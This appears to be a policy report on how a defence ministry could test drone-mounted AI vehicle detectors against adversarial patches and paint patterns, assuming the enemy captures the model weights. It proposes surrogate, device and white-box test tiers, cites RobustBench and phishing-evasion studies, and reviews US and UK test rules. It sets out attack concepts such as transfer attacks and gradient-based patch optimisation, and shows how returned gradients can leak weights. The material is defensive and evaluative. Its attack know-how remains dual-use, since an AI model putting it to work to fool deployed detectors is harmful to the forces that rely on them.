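A cipher's designer loses little by presuming that the enemy knows the design, because a good cipher stays secure even then. The AES standard is public, and an enemy who knows every detail of it still has to find the key. Shannon proved that a cipher can be perfectly secret even against an enemy with unlimited time, if there are as many possible keys as messages.

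Nobody can sell the ministry a detector with a comparable guarantee. Some defences come with a mathematical proof that no attack of a certain kind can succeed, but Wang and colleagues describe such defences as rare for detectors. One, ObjectSeeker, fails against large patches or several patches at once. Another, randomized smoothing, runs the model on many noisy copies of the image and combines the answers. It needs thousands of runs per frame, so a camera at 30 frames a second would require tens of thousands of runs a second.

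The other large difference is the key. Kerckhoffs wanted commanders to memorise it and to carry nothing that could help the enemy read their messages. A drone has to carry everything it needs to run its model. Shannon pointed out that a system with only one possible key has no secrecy, because the enemy can do whatever the rightful recipient does. A fleet with a single model is in much the same position. With ten variants, the enemy would have to guess which one it faced, but that adds only about 3.3 bits of uncertainty (log₂ 10), and each readable capture would reduce it.

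Kerckhoffs's principle combines a forecast with a design rule. The forecast is that the enemy will learn whatever an army carries into battle, and it applies to drones at least as well as to codebooks. The design rule is that the system must remain secure anyway, which cannot be guaranteed for any detector. The ministry can accept the forecast and measure how a leak would affect the drone without requiring the drone to meet the design rule.

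One difference between ciphers and detectors favours the vendor. Someone who breaks a cipher can read messages for months without the owner noticing, but an attack on a detector has to appear in front of a camera. Once drones have filmed the painted tanks, the developer can retrain the model, as Ukraine could for the striped trucks.

### Would the enemy bother with gradients?

Apruzzese and colleagues argue that real attackers mostly use simple tricks. They searched a public database of more than 1,600 reports of AI failures and found two results for "evasion" and six for "adversarial machine learning". They then examined a security company's records of phishing pages, which imitate a real site to steal passwords. The company's detector used image classifiers, and in July 2022 it gave uncertain results for 9,174 pages. The team went through about 4,600 of them to find 100 that an attacker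 might have altered to fool the detector.

In those 100 pages, attackers had changed the style of a company's name (25 pages), blurred its logo (23), cropped the image (20) or made other changes. None of the changes appeared to come from a gradient calculation, although the team says only the attackers could confirm this.

A 2021 contest gave a similar result. Entrants had to alter ten phishing pages so that all seven detectors would accept them, and could see only the detectors' scores. Four teams succeeded with all ten pages. The winners needed 320 queries, while the third-place entrant, who worked alone, needed 608 queries and 12 days. Both relied on their knowledge of how web pages work.

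Russia's zebra stripes fit this pattern, since they cost little and need no access to the model. An enemy that can hide its trucks with ordinary paint may never assign a specialist to extract the weights. The ministry should therefore test against cheap tricks too.

The phishing study is much weaker evidence that the ministry need not test against attackers who have the weights. The team looked only at pages that the detector had classified with low confidence, so the analysts would never have seen the most successful adversarial examples, which would have made it classify a fake page as genuine with high confidence. The phishers also had no access to the detector's weights, so the study cannot show what they would have done with them.

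Money also matters less to a state than to a phisher. A phisher wants to fool many people cheaply, whereas an army might spend heavily to hide one air defence battery. When a reviewer asked about state-backed attackers, Apruzzese and colleagues agreed that measuring the cost of an attack makes little sense if the attacker has unlimited resources.

Another reviewer wrote, in a comment that applies directly to the vendor's proposal, that it was reasonable to design a defence against attackers who can only send queries, but not one that works only because the attacker doesn't know what the defender is doing. The team called this point legitimate and agreed that defences would ideally withstand even attackers who know everything. They still defended research on attackers with limited knowledge, because such attackers are a likely threat.

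### What an attacker gains from knowing the defence

Experiments also provide evidence that openness can help attackers. For *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning*, Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum (2026) collected 181 image classifiers, some ordinary and some hardened. They used 18 as surrogates for nine transfer attacks on the rest. On average, the attacks worked better when the surrogate and target were both hardened or both ordinary.

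One of the stronger attacks, VNI-FGSM, produced these error rates on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Without an attack, the ordinary targets misclassified 24% of images and the hardened ones 28%.

| Attacker's surrogate | Errors by ordinary targets | Errors by hardened targets |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 58.16% | 30.01% |
| Hardened | 34.84% | 36.41% |

If the defender announces which kind of model it uses, the attacker will choose a matching surrogate. The defender does best to use a hardened model and accept 36.41% errors. If it keeps the choice secret, it can do slightly better by choosing at random. Let q be the probability that it uses an ordinary model. The attacker then does equally well with either surrogate when

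58.16q + 30.01(1 − q) = 34.84q + 36.41(1 − q)

This gives q = 21.5% and an error rate of 36.07%, so openness leaves the defender 0.34 percentage points worse off. Fenaux and colleagues repeated the calculation for each of the nine attacks on two sets of images. Openness made the defender worse off in 11 of the 18 cases, by between 0.02 and 1.04 points. When the attacker could also choose the best attack, openness made no difference on one set and left the defender 0.18 points worse off on the other.

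These small effects do little to support the vendor, because the attacker learned only whether the model was hardened, not its weights. The team left out white-box attacks because owners usually guard their models' parameters closely, and query attacks because owners can limit the rate of queries. Neither reason applies when an enemy has captured a drone and can test it on a bench.

How much the defender loses by being open also depends on a rule of their game, which makes an open defender commit to one kind of model. A standard result in game theory implies that the defender could announce the 21.5% mixture and lose nothing, as long as the attacker could not tell which kind of model it would face next. A force that fielded both kinds of drone could do this.

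Fenaux and colleagues also found, as did Djilani and colleagues, that ordinary surrogates make a hardened model look safer than it is, which counts against the vendor. Researchers usually use only ordinary surrogates, and Fenaux and colleagues calculate that this understated the damage to hardened targets by a factor of 2.15 on ImageNet and 3.73 on the other dataset, a set of small pictures in ten classes.

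### How long the secret has to last

The vendor has a better argument if the drones will be gone before the enemy can use their weights. Suppose that a force buys 2,000 drones with the same model and uses them up in 18 days. The invented values used earlier for the exposure window were an average wait of 20 days for a readable capture and then 15 days to prepare an attack. With those values, the enemy has a 1 − e^(−3/20), or 14%, chance of having a working attack before the last drone flies, and would have at most three days to use it.

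Kerckhoffs rejected a similar argument about ciphers. Some experts held that battlefield orders matter for only three or four hours, so a cipher that took the enemy that long to break would be good enough. They also said an army could always change the key. Kerckhoffs answered that some messages stay important for longer, such as those from a besieged town to the army coming to relieve it, and that once the enemy has broken one message, it can immediately read any others in the same key. He thought an army must be able to change keys, but called this a deceptive advantage that nobody should count on in a long campaign.

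The same applies if the next 2,000 drones carry the old model or a fine-tuned version of it, because the enemy may then have an attack ready on the first day. The presumption is weaker for a munition that a force uses up in weeks and replaces with one that carries an independently trained model. It is much stronger for a missile that a force stores for ten years and expects to use throughout a war, because an enemy that recovers a few readable missiles early on can prepare for all the others.

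### Would any useful model pass?

The vendor might object that a white-box requirement would leave the ministry with nothing to buy, since no detector comes with a guarantee. Scores for image classifiers show how far that is true. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, ranks hardened classifiers by their accuracy under AutoAttack when the attacker has the weights. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 RobustBench entries with ordinary models. The table shows the hardened model with the best score under attack on each set of images.

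| Images | Largest change to a pixel | Hardened model, normal images | Same model under attack | Best ordinary model, normal images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (10 classes) | 8/255 | 93.6% | 75.3% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | 8/255 | 75.1% | 44.8% | 96.1% |
| ImageNet (1,000 classes) | 4/255 | 78.8% | 62.1% | 91.0% |

The newest of these entries dates from 2024, so a more recent model might do better. Most other models score lower than these entries. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) reports scores under attack of 38.8% to 53.6% for 11 other ImageNet models from the leaderboard. If the ministry required 90% under white-box attack, every model that Bunzel examined would fail. However, the scores are weak evidence about painted vehicles, and detectors seem to have no equally established leaderboard.

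Demanding a high score would also have a cost on ordinary days. The 30 hardened ImageNet models averaged 73.1% on normal images, about 8.5 points less than ordinary models of the same design, and 46.7% under attack. An ordinary model typically gets almost everything wrong under such an attack. If a share q of images carries one, the hardened model is more accurate overall when

46.7q > 8.5(1 − q)

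Hardening does more good than harm only if q, the frequency of enemy attacks, exceeds about 15%. But the enemy chooses that frequency, and would presumably attack more often once it saw that the attacks worked.

The drop in performance may be smaller for roof patches. Wang and colleagues' training method reduced the detector's average confidence on unaltered street images by only 0.04.

The vendor's objection applies to a high pass mark, but the ministry can measure white-box performance without setting one. The invented drone described earlier finds 82% of vehicles when the attacker has no access and 40% when the attacker has the weights. The ministry might still buy it because nothing better is available, or because it doubts that this enemy will use such attacks. But it would know that a leak could cut the drone's detection rate by about half, and could decide how much to spend on protecting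 the key or preparing a replacement. If a rival drone scored 78% and 65%, the first drone would score higher in a test without the weights, although the second would lose far less in a leak.

### Models that never leave a guarded building

The presumption is weakest for a model that runs only on a guarded server, such as a detector that an intelligence centre might use to search satellite pictures for tanks. The enemy cannot recover that detector from a crash site, the centre controls who can send it images, and the enemy seldom learns what the detector found. Fenaux and colleagues' view that owners closely guard their parameters is reasonable here, and a test based on transfer attacks could be a fair guide to the danger.

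Such a model can still leak through the people and companies that handle it, such as the developer's engineers or a cloud company whose computers they used to train it. A chip supplier could add a hardware Trojan like those described earlier. The vendor might also sell the same model to another country or build it into a civilian product. Armed forces may also reuse models, so a detector that starts on a server could be on a drone a year later.

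Theft of a model can also be harder to notice than the loss of a drone, because the owner still has the original. The small YOLO detector that Wang and colleagues tested takes up 5 megabytes, so an insider could copy it in seconds.

The ministry can at least ask the vendor how many people have had access to the weights. Suppose 50 people have, and each has an independent 0.5% chance a year of leaking them or having them stolen. The chance of at least one leak or theft is then 22% in the first year and 71% over five years.

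## What do test rules require now, and how could an acceptance test allow for capture?

To measure how much a leak would harm the drone, the ministry needs a right to the weights and a test that uses them. American and British rules already give testers part of this. However, US policy covers attacks on AI models and equipment in enemy hands separately, and the main rules on each do not require testers to assume that the enemy has captured the model.

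### US rules on attacks against AI

The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) governs two kinds of test for AI-enabled systems. Operational tests check whether a system does its job under realistic conditions, and live-fire tests check how well it survives attack and how much damage it can do. The manual focuses on models trained on labelled examples, as most detectors are, and excludes generative AI.

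Live-fire tests must include "counter-AI techniques, data poisoning, interrogation, evasion, and extraction". Poisoning corrupts the data used to train or test a model, interrogation means querying the model, and evasion covers adversarial examples. The glossary defines extraction as retrieving information or features from data with AI techniques, so a programme could arguably meet the requirement without anyone trying to copy the model.

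The manual does not specify how much the attacker knows. Testers could meet the evasion requirement using surrogates alone or using the weights, and whether the drone passes could depend on which they use. The manual also does not mention captured equipment.

It does support the ministry's position on access. The programme manager must make trained models available to the test team, and the test organisations help to shape contracts that give them the architectures and trained parameters. The stated purpose is to check the developer's performance figures, but the same files are enough to run a white-box attack. A US vendor would therefore struggle to argue that giving weights to government testers is unprecedented.

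### US rules on equipment in enemy hands

The Department of Defense's *Critical Program Information (CPI) Identification and Protection* (2015) directs programmes to identify the parts of a system that would undermine US military superiority if an enemy obtained them. These can include software algorithms, so a detector's weights might qualify, although the instruction does not mention neural networks. The protection depends on the threat, the likelihood that an enemy will obtain the system, and the consequences if that happens, including the time and resources the United States would need to regain its advantage.

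A companion directive, the Department of Defense's *Anti-Tamper (AT)* (2015), is meant partly to make it harder for an enemy to develop countermeasures, such as a patch designed from captured weights. It requires people independent of the programme to check whether the anti-tamper protection meets its requirements, but does not call for any assessment of how well the weapon would work after the protection had failed.

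US policy therefore recognises capture as a risk. The U.S. Army's *Technology and Program Protection* lists "battlefield loss" beside espionage and sabotage. A programme that has to judge the consequences of losing a detector could commission a white-box test to measure them, which the two protection documents neither prevent nor require.

### Britain's directive and NIST's taxonomy

Britain's main rule is the Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (JSP 936, 2024). It uses "must" for compulsory steps and "should" for recommended ones. Security analyses must consider whether an adversary could use a misleading input to make a model give a wrong output. Assurance must also cover situations in which a system is likely to operate outside its design conditions, including through enemy action. Project teams must consider whether the system should then shut down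 safely or keep working.

The directive is weaker on access, since contracts only "should" consider access to data, algorithms and models. Its sections on security, suppliers and assurance do not specify how much an attacker is assumed to know, and they do not mention captured equipment.

NIST's taxonomy defines levels of attacker knowledge, which these rules lack, but it does not specify which attackers a defence ministry should test against. A contract that uses NIST's terms should leave the training data out of the definition of white-box access.

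### Changes in 2025 and 2026

The main US rules have changed little. *DoW Manuals & Publications*, an official list from the Department of War (the Pentagon's newer name), showed no amendment to the AI test manual as of July 2026. *DoW Issuances*, a similar list with entries up to late August, dates the last change to the instruction on critical information to 2020.

The Pentagon has supplemented the test rules with guidance. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) came out in February 2025, and a guidebook on autonomous systems from the Department of Defense (2025) followed in September. In February 2026 the Department of War's *Cyber Developmental Test and Evaluation* (2026) took effect. It calls for testers who are independent of the developers and imitate real attackers' tactics, and it allows a test to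 combine cooperation with the developer and attacks on the system. The three tiers proposed below need the same combination.

U.S. policy on small drones has moved towards buying and fielding them faster. The U.S. Army's *Department of the Army Small Unmanned Aircraft Systems Cybersecurity Interim Guidance* (2026) covers drones of up to 55 pounds (25 kilograms), except those that collect intelligence. Units can fly them without formal security authorisation as long as the drones and their controllers stay off the department's networks. The memo acknowledges that buying drones quickly and in bulk involves more cybersecurity risk. Commanders must still protect the data stored on the drones, but the memo does not mention AI models or capture. According to the Arms Control Association's *Pentagon Pursues ‘High-Low’ Approach to Drone Procurement*, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth has also reclassified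 small drones as "consumable commodities", closer to munitions than to aircraft.

None of the provisions described here requires a robustness test that assumes capture, though classified rules or the requirements of a particular programme might. If they don't, the ministry can write that assumption into its own contract.

### A test in three tiers

The ministry could test the same drone against three attackers with different levels of access.

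| Tier | What the attackers receive | What they may do |
|---|---|---|
| Surrogate | Public information about the drone | Design patterns on their own models |
| Device | Sealed production units | Run the units, query them and improve the patterns |
| White-box | Architecture, weights and code | Compute gradients and tailor the attack to this model |

In the **surrogate tier**, the attackers build several different surrogates. A reasonable set would include an older convolutional detector, a transformer-based one, a hardened one and a simple model trained on few pictures. Another should start from the public backbone that the vendor probably used. The attackers guess this backbone from job advertisements, published papers and the drone's hardware, as an enemy would. The ministry then asks the vendor which backbone it used, and if the guess was wrong, the attackers build one more surrogate.

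They also combine the surrogates into an ensemble and try methods that need no model, such as stripes, random patterns and nets. They must choose their patterns before they see how the drone responds, as an enemy without a captured unit would.

The testers should report both the average score across these patterns and the lowest score for any single pattern. The average indicates what a single tank crew could expect from its paint. An army that tries many patterns and watches which vehicles survive may eventually find the pattern that produced the lowest score.

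In the device tier, the units have to be the ones that troops will receive, with the same locks and software. A developer's board with open diagnostic ports would make the attackers look too strong, and a unit with extra protection would make them look too weak. The ministry might allow five units and two weeks. The attackers record how the detection rate falls as they make more queries, because that shows whether limiting the number of images would help.

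The independent anti-tamper evaluation can use the same units. If the evaluators read the weights in three days, the ministry knows that an enemy is likely to gain the access that the white-box tier assumes. If they fail, the ministry has some evidence for the vendor's claim of secrecy, although an enemy may have more time and more units.

In the white-box tier, testers check before attacking that the weights they received are the ones in the drone. They can run a thousand images through both the supplied model and the drone and compare the outputs. These can differ if the developer converted the model to run on small hardware, an effect the Department of Defense manual tells testers to consider.

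The testers then take the best patterns from the surrogate and device tiers and improve them with gradients. An attacker who has the weights can do everything the other attackers can, so the system's true score under white-box attack cannot be higher than its score under the other attacks. If the measured white-box score is clearly higher, the testers' attack was too weak, and they need to fix it before anyone relies on the result.

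### Flying the test

Testers can start most attacks by altering images, but they should put the final patterns on real vehicles. They print the patterns at the same size, fix them to the same vehicles and fly the same approaches in similar light. They also fly against a plain vehicle and one with a random pattern, to show how much of any loss in performance comes from the optimised pattern.

The number of approaches sets the precision. With n independent approaches and a detection rate p, the 95% margin of error is roughly

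1.96 × √( p(1 − p)/n )

For a rate of 78% and 100 approaches, the margin of error is about 8 percentage points. The testers should count each approach once, not each video frame, because consecutive frames look alike and are not independent evidence. They should also spread the approaches over perhaps ten patterns, because a hundred flights against one pattern would give a precise rate for that pattern but little information about others.

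The test would involve 500 approaches, 100 for each tier and 100 for each of the two comparison vehicles. If each approach takes ten minutes, two drones flying at once would finish in a little over five working days.

Each tier should count false detections as well as missed vehicles. An enemy might prefer to trick the drone into attacking a wooden decoy, and a model that mistakes a civilian van for an armoured vehicle is dangerous whether or not anyone caused the error deliberately.

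### What the vendor hands over

The contract should require the vendor to deliver:

- the architecture and weights in a form that allows gradient calculations, together with the converted version that runs on the drone;
- the code that prepares images, applies the confidence threshold and tracks objects;
- the name and version of any public backbone, and which layers the vendor retrained;
- the class list and a description of the training pictures, including which ones are public;
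- enough production units for the device tier and the anti-tamper evaluation;
- the same items for every later version of the model.

The ministry should agree this with the vendor before settling the price, since the vendor has little reason to hand over its weights once it has won the order. The British directive also asks for convincing evidence when suppliers use third-party software, so a British buyer has a further reason to ask about the backbone.

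### How the tester protects it

The white-box team can work on computers with no network connection, in a room where phones and storage drives are not allowed. The ministry should log every copy of the weights and destroy the copies after the test, keeping a digital fingerprint that shows which version the team tested. If the vendor trained the model on classified pictures, the Ministry of Defence directive gives the model at least the same classification as the pictures.

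The surrogate team must not see any of this material. If one person worked on both teams, their knowledge of the real weights could influence which surrogates they chose, and the ministry would no longer know what an enemy without access could do.

A vendor may offer to keep the weights on its own computer and return only gradients. That prevents careless copying, but it would not stop a dishonest tester from working out the weights. In the linear model used earlier, s = w·x + b, the gradient of the score with respect to the image is w, so one gradient reveals every weight except the constant b. Each gradient from a real network reveals less, but a white-box test needs many thousands of them, so the ministry has to rely mainly on choosing trustworthy testers.

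The patterns need as much protection as the weights, because an enemy with a photograph of a painted tank that the drone failed to detect could copy a working attack without having any model. Crews should cover the painted vehicles between flights, and the ministry should keep the successful patterns secret for as long as the model or a closely related one stays in service.

### A worked case

Suppose that a detector finds 78% of targets in the surrogate tier and 25% in the white-box tier. Suppose also that an enemy has a working attack built from the weights for 45% of the model's service life, the figure calculated earlier for a fleet that replaces its model every 60 days. If S is the surrogate score, W the white-box score and e the exposed share of the time, then

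average detection under attack = S − e(S − W)

This gives 78 − 0.45 × 53, or about 54%. A vendor who reported only the surrogate tier would promise 78%.

The formula also shows how much each remedy is worth. Under the same invented assumptions about capture, more frequent replacement would reduce e.

| New model every | Share of time exposed | Average detection under attack |
|---|---|---|
| 60 days | 45% | 54% |
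| 30 days | 15% | 70% |
| 15 days | 0% | 78% |

If the developer instead kept the 60-day cycle and hardened the model enough to raise its white-box score by 20 points, the average would rise by 9 points. Raising the surrogate score by 10 points would add 5.5 points. But hardening may lower the score on ordinary days. These replacement figures also assume that attacks on the old model do not carry over to the new one.

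### What the average hides

In a 60-day cycle, the drone finds 78% of the painted targets for about 33 days and 25% for about 27. The average is 54%, but the drone never performs at that rate, and its crews may not know when the change comes.

The failures also come together, because every drone carries the same model. Suppose a unit sends four drones at one painted tank. If each had an independent 54% chance of finding it, all four would miss about 4% of the time. With the two periods kept apart, the chance that all four miss is

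0.55 × 0.22⁴ + 0.45 × 0.75⁴ ≈ 14%

It is 32% during the exposed period alone. Even that figure is optimistic, because a pattern that defeats one drone will probably defeat the next one that approaches from the same side.

An enemy can also choose when to use the attack, and might keep the patterns hidden until an offensive, when the drones matter most. If 80% of the important targets appeared during the exposed period, the average over those targets would be 36%.

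The calculation also assumes that an enemy without the weights has nothing better than surrogates. If the score in the device tier were 50%, and the enemy had a working unit but no weights for another 25% of the time, the average would fall to 47%.

The 54% detection rate applies only to targets that carry an attack, so it understates how well the drone performs across the enemy's whole fleet. If the detector finds 90% of ordinary vehicles and the enemy paints the attack on 30% of its fleet, the drone finds 79% of all vehicles on average. A commander who cares about supply trucks in general could reasonably accept that. The exposed-period score is a better guide for a commander who must destroy a particular air defence battery, because the enemy will paint its most valuable equipment first.

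### Conditions in place of a bare pass or fail

If the pass mark were 70%, the drone in this case would pass on its surrogate score and fail on its white-box score. The ministry can accept the drone on conditions that address the weakness found in testing, rather than simply pass or fail it.

The ministry could keep the drone away from places where an error would be especially harmful, such as towns. It could also forbid attacks after the radio link fails, but that would remove much of the reason for putting a detector on board.

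**Human confirmation** guards well against false detections, because a person can see that a supposed tank is a van. It helps much less with missed targets, because the operator has nothing to confirm if the software never flags the painted truck. To find those targets, someone has to search the video without the software's help, so one operator could supervise fewer drones.

**A second sensor** can help if the enemy's pattern does not fool it too. Suppose that under white-box attack the camera finds 25% of the vehicles, and a thermal sensor finds 60% of the same vehicles. If their misses are independent, at least one of them finds

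1 − 0.75 × 0.40 = 70%

If the thermal sensor finds every vehicle the camera finds, the combination does no better than 60%. The ministry therefore has to test the two together. Accepting a target that either sensor reports also means accepting the false alarms of both, so a human may need to confirm each target.

Replacement dates limit how long one leak can matter. In the worked case, a 30-day limit would raise the average to 70%, which just meets the pass mark. The contract has to specify the replacement, how independently the vendor must train it and who pays for testing it. If the vendor misses the date, the drone's approval should lapse or fall back to stricter limits.

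**A retest after a confirmed loss** needs a careful definition of "confirmed", because strike drones normally don't return. It could mean that the enemy has displayed an intact computer module, or that the model has turned up in an enemy drone. A sudden fall in the detection rate would be another sign. Reviewers could check 20 painted vehicles that passed through the drones' view and raise an alarm if the software flagged fewer than 10. This rule would catch a fall from 78% to 25% about 99% of the time and give a false alarm about once in 800 checks. Someone would have to review the raw video to count the vehicles the software missed, and detections of vehicles on the same road may not be independent.

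A programme could add such a condition under existing US rules. The Department of Defense instruction requires the armed services to report the loss, compromise or theft of critical information. The AI test manual requires a programme to set criteria that trigger new tests after fielding, and a report of loss could be one of them.

The retest should use the lost model as one of the surrogates for attacking its replacement, since the enemy now has that model. The manual also tells testers to support returning to an earlier version if a fielded model performs badly. After a leak, going back could make matters worse, because the enemy may have captured the earlier version too.

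### A munition, a reusable drone and a server

The same conditions would not suit every system. The table gives a starting point for three of them.

| | Cheap one-way munition | Reusable drone | Model on a guarded server |
|---|---|---|---|
| White-box tier | In software for each new model, with a few flights | Full flight test | In software, to show what a theft would cost |
| Device tier | One or two units | Several sealed units | Queries through the normal interface |
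| Limit on use | A date by which the force must use the batch | Stricter limits when the link is down | Analysts use the output only as a lead |
| Human confirmation | Before the drone locks on | Before each strike | Before anyone acts on a detection |
| Second sensor | Only if it is cheap and light | Usually worth considering | A different satellite or type of image |
| Replacement | An independently trained model with each batch | On a fixed schedule, between flights | When accuracy falls or after a breach |
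| Retest | On evidence of a working attack | After any loss the enemy could recover intact | After a breach, or before anyone installs the model on a device |

Whether the munition is acceptable depends mainly on when it will be used. A batch that a force uses up in three weeks could be acceptable with a white-box score of 25%, but one that it stores for years should have to meet the same conditions as the reusable drone, or stricter ones.

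A reusable drone returns from most flights, so its crew notices when one is missing and can load a new model into the others. Retesting after each serious loss is therefore practical. The Arms Control Association notes that the Pentagon is also developing uncrewed ships and jet fighters, some projected to cost tens of millions of dollars each. The full test would cost a tiny fraction of the price of such a vehicle, and losing just one could expose the whole fleet.

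As long as the model stays on the server, the ministry can use the surrogate and query results to decide whether to accept it. The ministry should still record the white-box score. Its approval should cover only the server, and a copy on a drone would need a new test.

### Would it cost too much?

A vendor may object that three tiers and a week of flying are too much for a cheap drone. That depends on how many drones share the model. If the full test cost $300,000, it would add $30, or 0.5%, to the price of each of 10,000 drones priced at $6,000. For an order of 500, it would add $600 per drone, or 10%, which is much harder to justify.

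The ministry can use a reduced version of the test for small orders. Once the testers have the weights, white-box attacks on recorded images need computers and a few days of skilled work but no test range. The ministry could run these attacks on every model and pay for flights only when the result is close to the pass mark or the order is large. Testers can also reuse the surrogates and printed backgrounds for other drones, so later tests should cost less than the first.

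Skilled testers may be harder to find than money. The ministry can check a team's skill by first asking it to break a model that others have already broken.

### Would it delay the drones?

A test that needs a week of flights and two weeks of device access takes a long time in a war where models may last only a month or two. An army that is short of drones may be right to use untested ones rather than go without.

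The ministry could split the decision by accepting a first batch of 500 drones for two months, with strict limits on use, after the surrogate tier and the white-box attacks in software. The device tier and the flights would continue meanwhile, and the ministry would use their results to decide whether to take the rest. This gives troops some drones early and limits the number affected if the later tests go badly. Its weakness is political, because an army that depends on a drone will find it hard to reject. A fixed expiry date in the contract would help, since keeping the drone in service would then require a new decision.

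### Could the test itself leak the weights?

The vendor's best objection is that every tester who handles the model is another person who could copy it, and that a ministry that keeps the weights of all its weapons in one laboratory gives spies an attractive target.

Giving testers access to a model may add little to the existing risk of a leak. In the earlier example of 50 people with a 0.5% individual risk, five testers would raise the yearly chance of a leak from 22% to 24%. Those two extra percentage points matter little for a strike drone that the enemy may recover within weeks. But if only three people have ever handled a server model, five testers would raise the chance from 1.5% to 3.9%, so the ministry should use fewer people or test on the vendor's premises.

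Concentrating weights in one laboratory is a more serious problem, and counting people does not measure it. The laboratory should hold one vendor's model at a time and delete it before the next arrives. It should also keep its successful patterns separate from the reports that buyers read, because buyers need only the scores and conditions to make a decision.

A vendor that sees those patterns could also train its next model to resist them and little else. The US manual already requires test data that developers never see, and the ministry can apply the same rule to attacks. The ministry would show the vendor enough examples to fix the weakness and withhold others for the retest.
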